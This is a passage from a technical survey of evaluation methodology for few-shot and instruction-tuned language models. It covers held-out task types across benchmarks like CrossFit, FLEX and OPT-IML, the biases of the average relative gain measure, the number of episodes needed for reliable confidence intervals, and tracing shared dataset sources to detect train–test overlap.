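In practice, seen and unseen classes are less distinct than their definitions suggest. HuffPost, for example, consists of news headlines labelled by section. Its training classes include "parenting", "green", "style" and "food & drink", while its unseen classes include "parents", "environment", "style & beauty" and "taste". A model trained to recognise "parenting" headlines needs to learn little beyond the new label to recognise "parents" headlines.

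Domain transfer has similar problems. The definition requires the same classes in a different kind of text, but MR and SST-2 both consist of sentences from film reviews. SciTail's text is different because it comes from science questions, but none of the training datasets use its pair of labels, "entailment" and "neutral". RTE and QNLI have "entailment" and "not entailment", and MNLI has a third label for contradictions.

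Some assignments were also made for practical reasons. SNLI was a training dataset in earlier work that FLEX drew on. Bragg and colleagues moved it to the test side to compare their results with another research group's, and because the training data already included natural language inference. Its placement therefore isn't evidence that SNLI is particularly unlike MNLI.

Bragg and colleagues' own model starts from UnifiedQA, which was already trained on labelled data. Its results in the pretraining setting, with "no upstream training", therefore show what it can do without FLEX's training data, but not what a model can do with unlabelled text alone.

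### Holding out whole types

FLEX's training data includes inference and sentiment tasks, so its results don't measure how well the model would do on either without such training. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to measure this, so they trained a separate FLAN model to test each cluster. Besides the exception for inference and paraphrase detection, they made one for datasets that combine reading comprehension with common sense. These datasets had their own cluster, but it overlapped with the reading comprehension and common sense clusters, so the model tested on it was trained on none of the three.

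Sanh and colleagues trained a single T0 model and chose the held-out task types in advance: inference, coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing), word-sense disambiguation and sentence completion. One reason was that most people can judge whether one sentence follows from another without having practised it as a task. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) later retested T0 in *OPT-IML* and counted 11 test datasets across these four types. An advantage of fixing the choice is that people can download the same model that was tested. However, the results don't show how well T0 would handle other types, such as summarisation, without training on them. Sanh and colleagues also released two versions of T0 trained on more datasets, including some of the original version's test sets.

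MetaICL uses seven settings, most of them similar to CrossFit's. In one, the model is trained on large datasets and tested on small ones. Two settings test the model on classification, one after training on other classification tasks and the other after training on non-classification tasks. Another two do the same for question answering. Of the last two, one holds out natural language inference and the other holds out paraphrase detection.

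Wang and colleagues held out 12 of the 76 task types in Super-NaturalInstructions, a total of 154 tasks. These types include textual entailment (also called inference), coreference and dialogue act recognition, which means identifying what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as asking or agreeing. They also excluded training tasks that share a source dataset with a test task. Holding out task types alone would not prevent this overlap, because one dataset can supply tasks of several types.

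### Merging eight collections in OPT-IML

All these collections draw on the same public datasets, which became a problem when Iyer and colleagues at Meta AI combined eight of the collections to train and test OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's OPT language models. The eight were Super-NaturalInstructions, PromptSource, CrossFit, FLAN, the T5 tasks, ExMix (multi-task training data), UnifiedSKG (tasks about tables and databases), and a group of 14 datasets with written-out reasoning.

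Iyer and colleagues found "a significant overlap" between the collections, with SQuAD in almost all of them. They kept tasks from CrossFit, ExMix and T5 only if no other collection had them, because these three usually give the model only a short label such as "question:", whereas several of the others have full written instructions. Of T5's 36 tasks, seven datasets remained. Six are translation datasets. The seventh, the news-summary dataset CNN/DailyMail, is also in other collections, but Iyer and colleagues kept it because of its high quality.

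The eight collections had 2,207 tasks in total, and the merged one has 1,991. These tasks still come from fewer than 1,991 different datasets, because the rule didn't apply to duplicates among the other five collections. For example, the merged collection includes versions of COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, from Super-NaturalInstructions, PromptSource and FLAN. In one version, the correct output is the number of the right option, and in the others it is its text. Anyone holding out COPA has to find and hold out every version.

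Iyer and colleagues sorted the tasks into more than 100 categories. They mostly used the 76 types of Super-NaturalInstructions and combined categories that were nearly the same, such as "hate speech detection" and "toxic language detection". They unified the categories carefully only for the evaluation tasks, and their figure of 93 training categories is an estimate. They also removed prompts that changed the task, such as those that turn question answering into writing questions, because these would have put one type of task in another type's category.

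They then divided the collection to test three levels of generalisation:

- **Fully held out:** the model has trained on nothing from the category.
- **Partially held out:** the dataset is new, but the model has trained on others in its category.
- **Fully supervised:** the model has trained on the dataset, and only the test examples are new.

At the first two levels, as well as using category labels, Iyer and colleagues checked each pair of training and evaluation tasks for examples that shared a run of 13 words. They inspected by hand the roughly 14,000 pairs in which this overlap affected more than 1 per cent of the evaluation task. If training on one task would have given an unfair advantage on the other, they removed one of the two. They kept pairs that drew on the same broad source, such as Wikipedia, but had unrelated answers.

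One reason to test several levels is that they can give different answers to the same question. Iyer and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model on between 16 and 1,531 tasks to find out whether more tasks help. These are some of the zero-shot scores, mostly on ROUGE:

| Level | Category | 16 training tasks | 1,531 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully held out | Cause and effect | 17.1 | 62.1 |
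| Partially held out | Question answering | 15.3 | 65.1 |
| Fully supervised | Question answering | 86.8 | 86.4 |

A developer who looked only at results on new examples of known tasks would have concluded that adding tasks was pointless. The middle row also shows that training on a dataset from the same category can help very little. The 16 training tasks already included SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, but the model still did badly on RACE, the partially held-out question-answering dataset, whose questions are multiple-choice.

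Merging makes comparisons with earlier models harder. Only three of the 12 task types that Wang and colleagues held out were also fully held out in OPT-IML's evaluation, so the comparison with their model covers 44 tasks instead of 154. The comparison with FLAN covers 15 test sets, on which the larger OPT-IML model, with 175 billion parameters, averages 65.7 zero-shot against FLAN's 62.3. Four of the 15 were fully held out for FLAN but only partially held out for OPT-IML. Excluding those four increases OPT-IML's lead from 3.4 to 4.4 points, so they don't explain it. Iyer and colleagues caution against crediting the lead to the larger collection, because the models also differ in size and pretraining.

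The OPT-IML researchers later trained another version, OPT-IML-Max, on all 1,991 tasks in the collection. This left no unseen tasks in the collection, so they had to test the model on outside benchmarks.

### One dataset under every scheme

ANLI, an inference dataset whose makers collected examples that existing models got wrong, shows how much the word "unseen" can vary:

| Scheme | ANLI's role | Inference datasets in training |
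|---|---|---|
| CrossFit, random | Training | Many, including ANLI |
| CrossFit, classification | Test | MNLI, RTE, SciTail and others |
| CrossFit, half and half | Test | MNLI, RTE and others |
| CrossFit, non-classification | Test | None with that label |
| CrossFit, held-out inference | Test | None intended, though the published list includes one, SICK |
| CrossFit, held-out paraphrase | Training | Many, including ANLI |
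| FLEX | Not included | SNLI, in the equivalent position, is a test dataset after training on MNLI and RTE |
| FLAN | Test | None, and no paraphrase detection |
| T0 | Test | None, but paraphrase detection is in training |
| MetaICL, held-out inference | Test | None intended |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Test | None intended |
| OPT-IML | Test | None intended |
| OPT-IML-Max | Training | All in the collection |

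CrossFit's two remaining partitions involve only question answering, so ANLI has no role in them.

ANLI is a test task in most of these rows, and a paper could accurately call it unseen in all of them. But in CrossFit's classification partition the model has trained on several other inference datasets, while in FLAN it has trained on neither inference nor the closest related task. A high score in CrossFit shows that the model can apply a familiar skill to harder examples. A high score in FLAN is evidence that the model can follow an instruction to do something it hasn't trained on, unless it learned the task in pretraining. T0 is somewhere in between, because its training on paraphrases may have helped. Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether each follows from the other.

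### Where one task type ends and another begins

These divisions rely on sorting tasks into types, and the collections disagree about how to do that. QNLI, for example, uses inference labels, but the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which is reading comprehension. Ye and colleagues classify it as inference, while Bragg and colleagues label it "QA/NLI". For a model trained on question answering but not inference, QNLI is a new type of task under the first classification and arguably a familiar one under the second.

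The label given to a dataset can decide whether it counts as seen or unseen. WikiQA, like QNLI, pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them. Ye and colleagues put WikiQA under "other" classification, so in the held-out inference partition the model trains on WikiQA and is then tested on QNLI as a supposedly new type of task. They put a dataset of abductive inference, where the model picks the likelier explanation of some events, in a separate "other" category outside classification, and it is among the training tasks in the non-classification row above.

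Converting datasets to text can make task types even harder to separate. One of the PromptSource templates turns an inference example into a yes/no question about a short passage, which is the format of BoolQ. A model trained on BoolQ has already been trained on a very similar task, even if none of its training datasets is labelled "inference".

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are subjective. For example, toxicity detection can be rewritten as an inference task by asking whether a comment implies that it is toxic. They also found that a category's score may not measure what its name suggests. When they added some dialogue data to the training, the score for stereotype detection fell because the model stopped following the required answer format, not because it had become more biased.

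A more objective method would be to group tasks by how much training on one helps with another. CrossFit's results don't yet support such a grouping, since Ye and colleagues couldn't find a consistent pattern. Measuring the effect of each of 160 tasks on every other would also take more than 25,000 comparisons.

### How strict should a hold-out be?

The main argument for holding out a whole type of task is that a small amount of similar training can change a score greatly. Iyer and colleagues tested their model on two reasoning datasets whose reference answers include the reasoning steps. The zero-shot score was 2.4 with no data of this kind in training, and 31.3 when such data made up 1 per cent of the training mixture. With five solved examples in the prompt, the same change raised the score only from 22.0 to 32.0, so much of the zero-shot gain probably came from simply learning to write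 out the steps. Even this much practice undermines the claim that a model can work out a new type of task from instructions.

A strict hold-out also protects against duplicates that nobody has noticed. If a builder removes all sentiment data from training, it no longer matters much whether two sentiment datasets contain the same reviews. But a strict hold-out doesn't protect against overlap between categories. For example, e-SNLI, one of the reasoning datasets in OPT-IML's sources, adds written explanations to the examples in SNLI. A rule based only on categories could put e-SNLI in training under "reasoning" and SNLI in the test set under "inference". A text comparison like Iyer and colleagues' is better suited to finding such a pair.

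Strict hold-outs can require a lot of computation. Training the largest OPT-IML model took 128 graphics processors 72 hours. Its test set covers ten categories, so FLAN's procedure of training a separate model for each would have required up to ten such runs. Developers would normally want to train the released model on everything, so none of these models would be the one people use. Strict hold-outs also shrink the training set, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of data. CrossFit, for example, has 29 training tasks when multiple choice is held out.

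Strict hold-outs can also measure an ability that few users need. Someone who wants to sort customer complaints doesn't mind if the model has trained on other complaints or on film reviews. A test on new datasets of known types is more realistic for this use, provided that they share no examples or source texts with the training datasets.

For most collections, the best compromise is probably to test one model at several levels, as Iyer and colleagues and Bragg and colleagues did, and report each level separately. The builder can hold out a few types completely, along with any type a sceptical reader might consider the same, and hold out individual datasets from the rest. Publishing the full list of training and test datasets with their labels also lets readers who would group the datasets differently recalculate the averages.

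## Drawing few-shot samples and scoring the collection

A few-shot score depends on which examples the model gets, as well as on how the tasks are divided. One set of 16 film reviews may cover the usual ways of praising a film, while another may include several sarcastic ones that teach the model very little. Builders therefore draw several samples for each unseen task. They then have to combine the results into one number, even though the tasks use different metrics.

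### How CrossFit draws its samples

Ye and colleagues turn each dataset into a few-shot task in four steps:

1. Set aside the test examples. These are the dataset's original development set, or 20 per cent of the data if it has no such set.
2. From the original training set, draw 16 examples per class for a classification task, or 32 in total for most other tasks.
3. Draw a development set of the same size.
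4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are five random draws, keeping the same test examples throughout.

In CrossFit, a sentiment dataset with two classes has 32 training and 32 development examples in each draw. With five draws for each of its 160 tasks, the collection has 800 few-shot problems.

Ye and colleagues use the original development sets for testing, probably because some dataset makers, including GLUE's, keep their test labels private. But development sets are public, so a base model may have trained on them.

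For each draw, they fine-tune the model with nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, and check it on the development set every 100 steps up to 1,000. This produces up to 90 versions to choose from. With 32 development examples, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about three percentage points, so the chosen version may score highest by chance. The whole procedure takes about four hours per task on one graphics processor.

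### Average relative gain

CrossFit's tasks use seven measures, including accuracy, ROUGE and correlation. A ten-point rise in accuracy doesn't mean the same as a ten-point rise in ROUGE, so Ye and colleagues average percentage changes instead of raw scores. For test task *i*, let *b_i* be the score after fine-tuning on the few-shot examples alone, and *s_i* the score when the model has first had upstream training. The average relative gain (ARG) over *n* test tasks is:

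ARG = (100% / *n*) × Σ (*s_i* − *b_i*) / *b_i*

For example, upstream training might raise the score on one task from 50 to 70, a 40 per cent gain, and lower the score on another from 40 to 30, a 25 per cent loss. The average relative gain (ARG) is then (40 − 25) / 2 = 7.5 per cent.

This measure gives too much weight to small changes in low scores. A task whose score rises from 2 to 4 per cent has a relative gain of 100 per cent. In a partition with 20 test tasks, this alone adds five points to the ARG. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of errors but adds less than 0.3 points.

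| Change in accuracy | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 100% | 2% |
| 50 to 70 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 90 to 95 | 5 | 5.6% | 50% |

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) uses the measure in the last column, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. This measure exaggerates small changes near the top of the scale, which is the opposite of ARG's bias.

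Relative gains also depend on which method is the baseline. Suppose method A scores 40 on one task and 50 on another, while method B scores 50 and 40. With A as the baseline, B has an ARG of (25 − 20) / 2 = 2.5 per cent. A has the same ARG with B as the baseline, so each method appears to beat the other. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on measuring computer performance, warns that rankings based on the ordinary mean of such ratios can change with the choice of baseline. The geometric mean avoids this problem but requires positive scores, and some of CrossFit's measures are correlations, which can be zero or negative. Such scores are a problem for ARG too. If a correlation improves from −0.02 to 0.04, the formula gives a loss of 300 per cent.

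*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on seven research tasks, still uses essentially the same formula. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) instead averages each model's rank on each task, which works when tasks use different measures but discards the size of the differences between models' scores. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) mainly reports absolute gains, with relative gains as a supplement. This is probably the best option when the tasks share a measure. When they don't, the builder should at least publish the baseline for every task, so that readers can see which gains started from near zero.

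Any average also gives developers an incentive to concentrate on a few tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that the easiest way to top a leaderboard that ranks by mean score is to train on the datasets with the largest potential gains until those gains make up the deficit. With ARG, those datasets would often be the ones with the lowest baselines. Accidental overlap between the training data and even one low-baseline test dataset could also raise the score for the whole collection.

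### CrossFit's results

Ye and colleagues mainly used BART-Base, a text-to-text model with 139 million parameters. They compared ordinary multi-task training with three forms of meta-learning, and found average gains in every partition:

| Partition | ARG, multi-task training | ARG, best of three meta-learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.06% | 28.50% |
| Classification | 11.68% | 13.36% |
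| Half and half | 11.82% | 14.34% |
| Non-classification | 11.91% | 14.14% |
| Held-out inference | 16.94% | 14.46% |
| Held-out paraphrase | 18.21% | 21.57% |
| Held-out reading comprehension | 32.81% | 28.85% |
| Held-out multiple choice | 12.20% | 7.67% |

The 35 per cent gain in the random partition may be largely due to one or two tasks. *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) reports a later experiment with BART-Base on the same partition that left out two of the 20 test tasks, FreebaseQA (trivia) and Yelp Polarity (reviews), because performance on them was "unusually unstable". Multi-task training gained only 9.74 per cent on the other 18. If those 18 had averaged the same gain in the original experiment, the two missing tasks would have needed an average gain of about 263 per cent to bring the ARG up to 35. The later experiment used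 a newly trained model, so the missing tasks may not explain the whole difference, but it would be unwise to quote 35 per cent as a typical gain.

Three partitions share the same ten classification test tasks but differ in whether their training tasks are all classification, half classification or entirely non-classification. Multi-task training gained about 12 per cent in all three, so Ye and colleagues called their task categories flawed.

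This result may not hold for other training methods. In *Learning to Initialize*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2023) used CrossFit tasks to study prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short series of artificial tokens placed before the input. With MAML, a meta-learning method, upstream training on classification tasks raised scores on new classification tasks by 20.16 per cent, while training on other tasks raised them by 6.34 per cent. With multi-task training, classification tasks lowered the scores by 5.64 per cent, while other tasks raised them by 4.97 per cent. The type of training task did matter here, but which type worked better depended on the training method.

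These percentages aren't comparable with CrossFit's because Qin and colleagues measured gains over a different baseline, prompt tuning without upstream training. Fine-tuning the whole model, also without upstream training, beat that baseline by 16.02 per cent on the classification tasks. Most of MAML's apparently large gain therefore came from the weak baseline.

An average can also hide tasks that got worse. Across all of CrossFit's partitions and training methods, 51.47 per cent of the test results improved by more than 5 per cent, 35.93 per cent changed by less than that, and 12.60 per cent got worse by more than 5 per cent. Ye and colleagues call the first group's improvements significant, but the threshold is a relative change, not a statistical test. A task with a baseline score of 10 passes it by gaining just over half a point.

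Performance got worse on tasks including CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a task that involves splitting web addresses into words. Ye and colleagues suggest that these tasks resemble BART's pretraining, in which the model learned to repair damaged text, and that upstream training made the model forget some of this skill, but they didn't test this explanation.

They also found that tasks that gained from multi-task training tended to gain from MAML, with a rank correlation of 0.66 in the random partition. They infer that both methods learn similar things from the training tasks. However, both gains are measured against the same baseline scores. If a task's baseline is low by chance, both methods will seem to help with it, so some correlation would appear even if the methods had nothing in common.

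To test whether more upstream data helps, Ye and colleagues gave the model two, four and eight times as many examples of each training task in the held-out paraphrase partition. Eight times as much data improved the ARG by only about 4 per cent, and the effects on the four test tasks were inconsistent. This justified keeping the training tasks small, which saves computation, but the evidence comes from one experiment with one type of test task. However, in Qin and colleagues' classification experiment, multi-task training improved with more upstream data, while MAML did best with the original 16 examples per class.

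Ye and colleagues also tested three tasks with training sets larger than the few-shot ones and found that upstream training still helped with up to about 2,000 examples. The gain remained for CommonsenseQA even with the full dataset, but it faded for MNLI, which has far more data.

### How many episodes are enough?

Five draws per task show only roughly how much the score depends on the choice of examples. Bragg and colleagues therefore worked out how many draws FLEX would need to give accurate 95 per cent confidence intervals. Such intervals should contain the model's true average accuracy in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

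The error in an average score has two sources. Some training samples are more helpful than others, and each episode uses a limited number of test examples. If accuracy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of σ, the true accuracy is *p*, and there are *E* episodes with *m* test examples each, the standard error of the average is approximately:

√[ (σ² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*) / *E* ]

More test examples reduce only the second term inside the round brackets, while more episodes reduce both. Bragg and colleagues assumed that σ was five percentage points. For a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent and 470 test examples per episode, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side then behaves roughly as follows:

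| Episodes | Width of the interval | How often it contains the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown, because one episode gives no estimate of σ | Unknown |
| 5 | ±4.8 points | 88% |
| 10 | ±3.4 points | 92% |
| 60 | ±1.4 points | Almost 95% |
| 90 | ±1.1 points | Almost 95% |

With five episodes, even unlimited test examples would only narrow the interval to ±4.4 points. The interval also misses the true value too often, because an estimate of σ from five scores is sometimes much too small.

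To find the best design, Bragg and colleagues compared many combinations of episode count, number of test examples and computing budget. For each, they simulated 1,000 evaluations of a model with a preset true accuracy and counted how often the confidence interval contained that accuracy. They repeated this for true accuracies from 30 to 95 per cent. At every budget, it took more than 60 episodes to bring the success rate within one percentage point of 95 per cent. Earlier benchmarks, including CrossFit, had used one, five or ten episodes.

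Each extra episode requires training the model again, which took Bragg and colleagues' model a little over a minute and a half. The smallest budget that allowed more than 60 episodes with a sensible number of test examples was 36 hours on one GPU. Increasing it to 48 hours narrowed the interval by 13 per cent, and the next three increases of about 12 hours each narrowed it by 9, 7 and 5 per cent. They chose 48 hours, which allows 90 episodes per dataset with an average of about 470 test examples each. Training for 90 episodes on each of the 12 test datasets takes about 29 of those hours, and most of the rest is spent on predictions.

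The simulation somewhat underestimated how much accuracy varies. When Bragg and colleagues ran their model without upstream training, the standard deviation of few-shot accuracy exceeded the assumed five points on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the film reviews in MR, it was 10.5 points, which gives an interval of about ±2.2 points with 90 episodes. With five episodes, the interval would have been about ±9 points, which is wide enough to hide most differences between methods.

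FLEX also gives every method the same episodes, so a researcher can subtract one method's score from another's in each episode. An unusually hard training sample affects both scores, and its effect largely cancels out. This approach can detect smaller differences than comparing the methods' separate confidence intervals, but only if researchers publish the result for each episode, as Bragg and colleagues recommend.

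### FLEX's results

Since all the FLEX test datasets are classification tasks, Bragg and colleagues can average accuracy directly:

| Kind of transfer | Zero-shot, no upstream training | Zero-shot, with upstream training | Few-shot, no upstream training | Few-shot, with upstream training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.5 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| Domain | 67.9 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 86.8 |
| Task | 36.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 62.4 |
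| All 12 datasets | 56.5 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

Upstream training raised average accuracy by 14.5 points when the model had no examples of the test task, and by 8.6 points when it had a few. The gain may be smaller with examples because they can show the model what the labels are and how to use them, which it could also have learned from similar datasets.

In domain transfer, adding the few examples after upstream training slightly lowered accuracy. The clearest case is SNLI, the inference dataset, where accuracy fell from 83.3 to 80.9. The model had already learned inference from several large datasets, and fine-tuning it for 400 steps on at most 15 examples probably made it worse. But in task transfer, a few examples raised accuracy from 41.1 to 62.4, far more than upstream training did.

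The choice of measure affects how large an improvement looks. Under CrossFit's formula for average relative gain (ARG), the FLEX few-shot improvement of 8.6 points becomes about 14 per cent, and the zero-shot improvement of 14.5 points becomes about 29 per cent. The few-shot figure is close to CrossFit's result for classification tasks, although the models, test datasets and numbers of examples all differ.

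### Choosing prompts and settings with extra labels

Developers may report that a model had five examples when they used hundreds more to choose the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, developers must make every choice using only the few examples provided. A third category covers methods that also learn from other datasets, as in CrossFit and FLEX with upstream training. Scores from the three categories aren't directly comparable.

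To measure the advantage of extra labels, Perez and colleagues tested nine language models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on completing factual statements such as where Dante was born. They had 41 types of fact and about 12 candidate prompts for each. The model got five solved examples, and the researchers chose the prompt in one of three ways:

- **Cross-validation:** hide one of the five examples, test whether the model can predict its answer from the other four, and repeat for each example.
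- **Minimum description length:** give the model the examples one at a time, and measure how well it predicts each answer from the earlier ones.
- **Held-out labels:** choose the prompt with the highest accuracy on other labelled examples.

The first two methods, which use only the five examples, chose prompts that were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than those chosen with held-out labels. These prompts were only slightly better than ones picked at random, and for most model sizes cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56 per cent of the time. Using up to 40 examples didn't consistently help.

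The gap of 5 to 7 points may be slightly overstated, because Perez and colleagues chose the best prompt by its accuracy on the test examples. A prompt chosen on separate labelled data wouldn't have that advantage. The models also date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

Settings for fine-tuning had a similar effect. ADAPET, a few-shot method that outscored competing methods on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, has two settings that its developers had chosen with validation data. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these settings with 32 training examples per task. The average score was 77.2 with the best combination for each task, 73.9 with a random one, and 73.0 with the one chosen by cross-validation. Two older methods had scored 74.1 and 76.8, so ADAPET no longer led without the extra validation labels.

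Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision, and reporting all the prompts and settings considered. By this standard, the count for a CrossFit result must include the development examples. FLEX provides no development examples for its test episodes, but a developer who tries many methods on the public FLEX datasets and publishes only the best is still using those datasets' labels to choose a method. Neither benchmark's sampling procedure can prevent this kind of selection.

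### Training on unlabelled test text

Some benchmarks let developers train on the test questions without their answers. RAFT, a 2021 collection of text classification tasks, gives participants 50 labelled examples per task and the unlabelled test set, and encourages them to pretrain on the test set. FLEX provides no unlabelled data, for the same reason it provides no development examples.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, tested whether this practice inflates scores. The experiment used 25 classification tasks and two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. For each task, Dubey drew 50 or 100 labelled training examples, a test set of 50 to 500 examples, and an equally large set of other texts from the same dataset. Dubey then compared three versions of the model:

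1. One that pretrained on the other texts before fine-tuning on the labelled examples.
2. One that pretrained on the test texts, without their labels, before the same fine-tuning.
3. One that went straight to fine-tuning.

The difference between the first and third versions measures the benefit of extra text from the dataset, and the difference between the second and first measures any further advantage of test text. Dubey repeated the experiment with 20 to 100 random draws per task, depending on the size of the test set, and evaluated 81,000 models in total.

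Pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by between 2.2 and 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Using the test texts instead of the other texts changed the average by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. Averaged over all these settings, the difference was slightly positive for 12 tasks and slightly negative for 13, and it was less than one point for every task. Dubey found the same pattern with Mistral 7B, a larger model, after pretraining it on the test prompts and testing it without labelled examples.

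These results suggest that pretraining on test text is no worse than pretraining on other text from the same source. It can still make a comparison unfair, because a competitor who used no text from the dataset would miss a gain of several points. The experiment didn't cover methods that guess labels for the test examples and train on the guesses, or developers who read the test set and adjust their method to suit it.

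Dubey also checked what would have happened with only one random draw per task, which is often all a benchmark provides. In 47 per cent of these single-draw experiments with BERT and GPT-2, using test text would have appeared clearly helpful or harmful, although the full data showed neither effect. Averaging over 25 tasks did not make up for having only one training sample from each.

Dubey also applied a statistical test for contamination to two copies of Mistral 7B, using one dataset of news articles. The test flagged the copy pretrained on unlabelled test text (*p* = 0.015) but not the copy pretrained on other articles (*p* = 0.33), although their accuracy did not detectably differ. A positive result from such a test therefore does not by itself show that a score is too high.

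## Tracing datasets that share a source

In Dubey's experiment, the developer knew which models had trained on test texts. But in a large collection, the same texts can end up in both the training and test data without anyone noticing, because a dataset derived from another usually has a new name. To find such cases, an auditor has to trace each dataset back to its source material.

### How to trace a source

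The audit has five steps:

1. For every dataset, record separately where its texts, questions and labels came from.
2. If they came from another dataset, trace that one too, until you reach material that isn't a dataset, such as a Wikipedia article.
3. Group the datasets that have any of this material in common.
4. Compare the groups with the partition, and pick out those with members on both the training and the test side.
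5. For each of these, work out what the datasets share and whether the same examples could be on both sides.

Texts, questions and labels need separate entries because datasets often share only some of them. Three of CrossFit's tasks, for example, come from SQuAD:

| Task | Texts | Questions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with its paragraphs | Wikipedia paragraphs | Written by crowdworkers | The answer, as marked in the paragraph |
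| SQuAD without its paragraphs | None | From SQuAD | From SQuAD |
| QNLI | Sentences from SQuAD's paragraphs | From SQuAD | Whether the sentence contains SQuAD's answer |

QNLI's labels look new but follow from SQuAD's, since anyone who knows where the answer is also knows which sentence contains it.

Recording the specific article or paragraph a dataset uses is much more useful than recording only "Wikipedia". Many reading datasets use Wikipedia, so an audit that recorded only that would link most of them, and such a broad link may not matter much. SQuAD and BoolQ both use Wikipedia paragraphs, but Khashabi and colleagues report that the two datasets "barely benefit each other" in training, although SQuAD 2.0 did help with one altered version of BoolQ in their pilot.

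### Shared references in CrossFit

Ye and colleagues published what an auditor needs for a first pass: the reference for each of their 160 tasks and the full task lists for each partition. A quick check is to count the test tasks that have the same reference as a training task:

| Partition | Test tasks | Sharing a reference with a training task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 10 |
| Classification | 10 | 2 (both from ETHOS) |
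| Half and half | 10 | 2 (both from ETHOS) |
| Non-classification | 10 | 1 (Yelp) |
| Held-out inference | 8 | 2 (SICK and WNLI) |
| Held-out paraphrase | 4 | 0 |
| Held-out reading comprehension | 9 | 2 (SQuAD and HotpotQA) |
| Held-out multiple choice | 22 | 0 |

The random partition has the most overlap because some references cover many tasks. Of the 160 tasks, seven come from the hate speech dataset ETHOS, ten from the grammar benchmark BLiMP, and eleven from the tweet classification benchmark TweetEval. A random split will almost certainly put tasks from each of these sources on both sides.

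A shared reference is only a reason to look more closely. The ten cases in the random partition range from the same task under two names to tasks that have little in common:

| Test task | Training tasks with the same reference | What they appear to share |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, from SuperGLUE | RTE, from GLUE | The whole task |
| QNLI | SQuAD, with and without paragraphs | Texts, questions and, indirectly, labels |
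| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | Yelp reviews, star rating | Kind of text, and almost the same label |
| ETHOS, on disability and on sexual orientation (two tasks) | Five other ETHOS tasks | Probably the same comments, with different labels |
| Break, splitting a question into steps | Break, a higher-level version | The task, and possibly some questions |
| RACE, high school | RACE, middle school | The task, but with different exams |
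| BLiMP (two tasks) | Eight other BLiMP tasks | Format, but each covers a different grammatical pattern |
| TweetEval, irony | Eight other TweetEval tasks | Tweets, but for different tasks |

RTE, an inference dataset, causes the clearest problem. GLUE and SuperGLUE both include it, so CrossFit has two copies. In the random partition, the model trains on one copy and is tested on the other as an unseen task. Ye and colleagues may have noticed the duplicate in other partitions, because their held-out inference partition and their extra partition for testing on GLUE both leave out the SuperGLUE copy.

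### Shared datasets and shared examples

A dataset can appear in both the training and test tasks without the examples overlapping. CrossFit usually draws its training and test examples from different parts of the original dataset, so if both copies of RTE keep the same split, the model never trains on an example it is tested on.

The overlap still changes what the score measures. Upstream training uses the training and development examples from all five random draws, so the model may have trained on up to 320 examples of RTE before the few-shot stage begins. If so, its score measures how well it handles new examples of a known task rather than how well it learns a new task from 32 examples.

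The division into training and development sets offers less protection in two situations. One is when a dataset has no official development set, so the conversion script has to set aside test examples. For example, if several ETHOS tasks label the same comments and the scripts set aside a different 20 per cent for each task, a comment in one task's test set could be a training example for another. The model wouldn't have trained on the label it has to predict, but training on a label for hate speech about gender may help it predict that the same comment isn't about disability.

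If a derived dataset uses new splits of the source material, its development set may contain examples from the original training set. To rule this out, an auditor has to compare the examples themselves.

Few-shot sampling limits how many test sentences a model sees in training, whereas training on whole datasets does not. In CrossFit's extra partition, models train on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film reviews, and are tested on SST-2, which has different references but consists largely of the same sentences. Rotten Tomatoes has about 10,700 sentences, and SST-2's development set, which serves as the test, has 872. If a model trains on 320 sentences drawn at random from Rotten Tomatoes, about 26 of them will also be in the SST-2 test, or 3 per cent of that test.

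### Links that the references don't show

SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes show that a check of references can also miss real overlap. Quoref and MOCHA may be a second case. Quoref is a test task in the random partition, and the training tasks include MOCHA, a dataset for building metrics that score answers to reading-comprehension questions. Some of MOCHA's questions may come from Quoref, but CrossFit's table gives only MOCHA's own reference, so it can't confirm or rule out the overlap. An auditor should mark the pair as unresolved and search MOCHA for Quoref's passages.

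The published scores don't settle it either, but they give some idea of how large the effects could be. Ye and colleagues report gains for QNLI and Quoref in two partitions each:

| Test task | Partition | Gain, multi-task training | Gain, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Random, with SQuAD in training | 15.89% | 11.55% |
| QNLI | Held-out inference, without SQuAD | 10.88% | 10.94% |
| Quoref | Random, with MOCHA in training | 25.47% | 3.99% |
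| Quoref | Held-out reading comprehension, without MOCHA | 12.25% | 4.64% |

With multi-task training, both gains are larger when the possibly related dataset is among the training tasks. But the random partition also has at least twice as many training tasks, including other inference and reading-comprehension datasets, and any of these could explain the difference. With meta-learning, the gains are almost the same either way, so if the shared material does help, it apparently doesn't help every training method.

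### SICK on both sides

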